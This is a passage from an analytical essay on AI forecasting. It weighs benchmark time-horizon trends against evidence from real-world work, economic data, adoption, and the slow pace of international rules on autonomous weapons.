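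The pass-through might fall because the two kinds of work need different data. A computer can test whether a new algorithm trains a model faster and try again within minutes, but nobody can test advice on a company merger that way. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this division is too simple, since progress in work that is easy to check might eventually spread to work that is hard to check.

METR's latest tests fit the distinction fairly well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the time horizon measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff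 considered none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models were still improving at designing evaluations, with newer ones such as Opus 5.5 moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Data from companies' own work show a bigger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the horizons OpenAI and Google found on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam concluded that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice.

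If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, those forecasts would be less than two years late and still right about the pace. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, real work would reach any given horizon about 22 months after the benchmark did. Naam's finding that the gap is widening is more serious. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October 2026. But four months is a short time to establish that the gap is widening, and the larger figure in each comparison is itself an extrapolation. If the gap keeps widening, that will be good evidence that the pass-through is falling.

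Even within AI research, an acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI can improve only some of the algorithms. If a training run divides its computing equally between two processes and AI improves one of them without limit, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. While it lasts, a spurt would look to a forecaster much like the start of an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

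### Adoption and law

The best case for continuing to use human trends is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world at about the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies. They distinguished between inventing a method, developing products, and the slow process in which people and organisations learn to use those products. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers.

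On this view, fast progress in AI ability does not spoil forecasts of AI's effects, because other factors have always limited how quickly those effects arrive. Hospitals and courts, for example, have good reasons to be slow to adopt a tool whose mistakes can ruin lives. In the same way, any trend would continue under new researchers if something other than the researchers was limiting it. Consistent with this view, Kapoor was not surprised by METR's results on open-ended tasks, though he welcomed the more creative tests, Newsroom America reports.

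The economic evidence so far supports forecasts based on human trends. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Productivity is the better test of adoption, because construction spending would raise output for a while even if the finished data centres were useless.

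Extrapolated forecasts of AI's economic effect remain low because they count only the work that current AI could affect, an approach Erdil criticised. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. According to Erdil, the calculation starts with the 20% of US work, measured by wages, that language models might affect, and assumes that automation would be profitable for 23% of it. That leaves 4.6% of work, on which costs fall by about 15%. The method is sensible for the AI of 2024, but it leaves out work that AI could not do then and can do later. Furman's figures are consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but they don't confirm it because most of the decade is still to come.

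Revenue growth is harder to reconcile with the comparison to electricity, since customers do not usually increase their spending on a technology several-fold each year while they work out how to use it. Some of the spending may be on experiments that companies later abandon. But software needs no new building, and an AI agent can use the programs an office already has. Adoption has been fastest inside AI companies, where Claude came to write nearly all of Anthropic's code in under two years. A new organisation that starts with AI staff would not have to retrain anyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent would then apply to its older competitors.

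Law and diplomacy have more clearly kept to their usual pace. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* in The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. A forecaster who used the record of earlier arms talks to predict in 2013 that agreement would take more than a decade would have been right, despite the changes in AI since then.

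Institutions can move faster when people think they must. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, whereas most earlier vaccines had taken many years. Alarm about AI might well provoke a similar response, and a forecaster who treats political delay as fixed would miss it.

Without such a response, a forecast of slow lawmaking can be accurate and still leave a government badly prepared. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to plan beforehand. Even the present pace is a problem, because time horizons that keep doubling every 131 days will grow almost 50-fold in the two years the Geneva experts have to write their draft.
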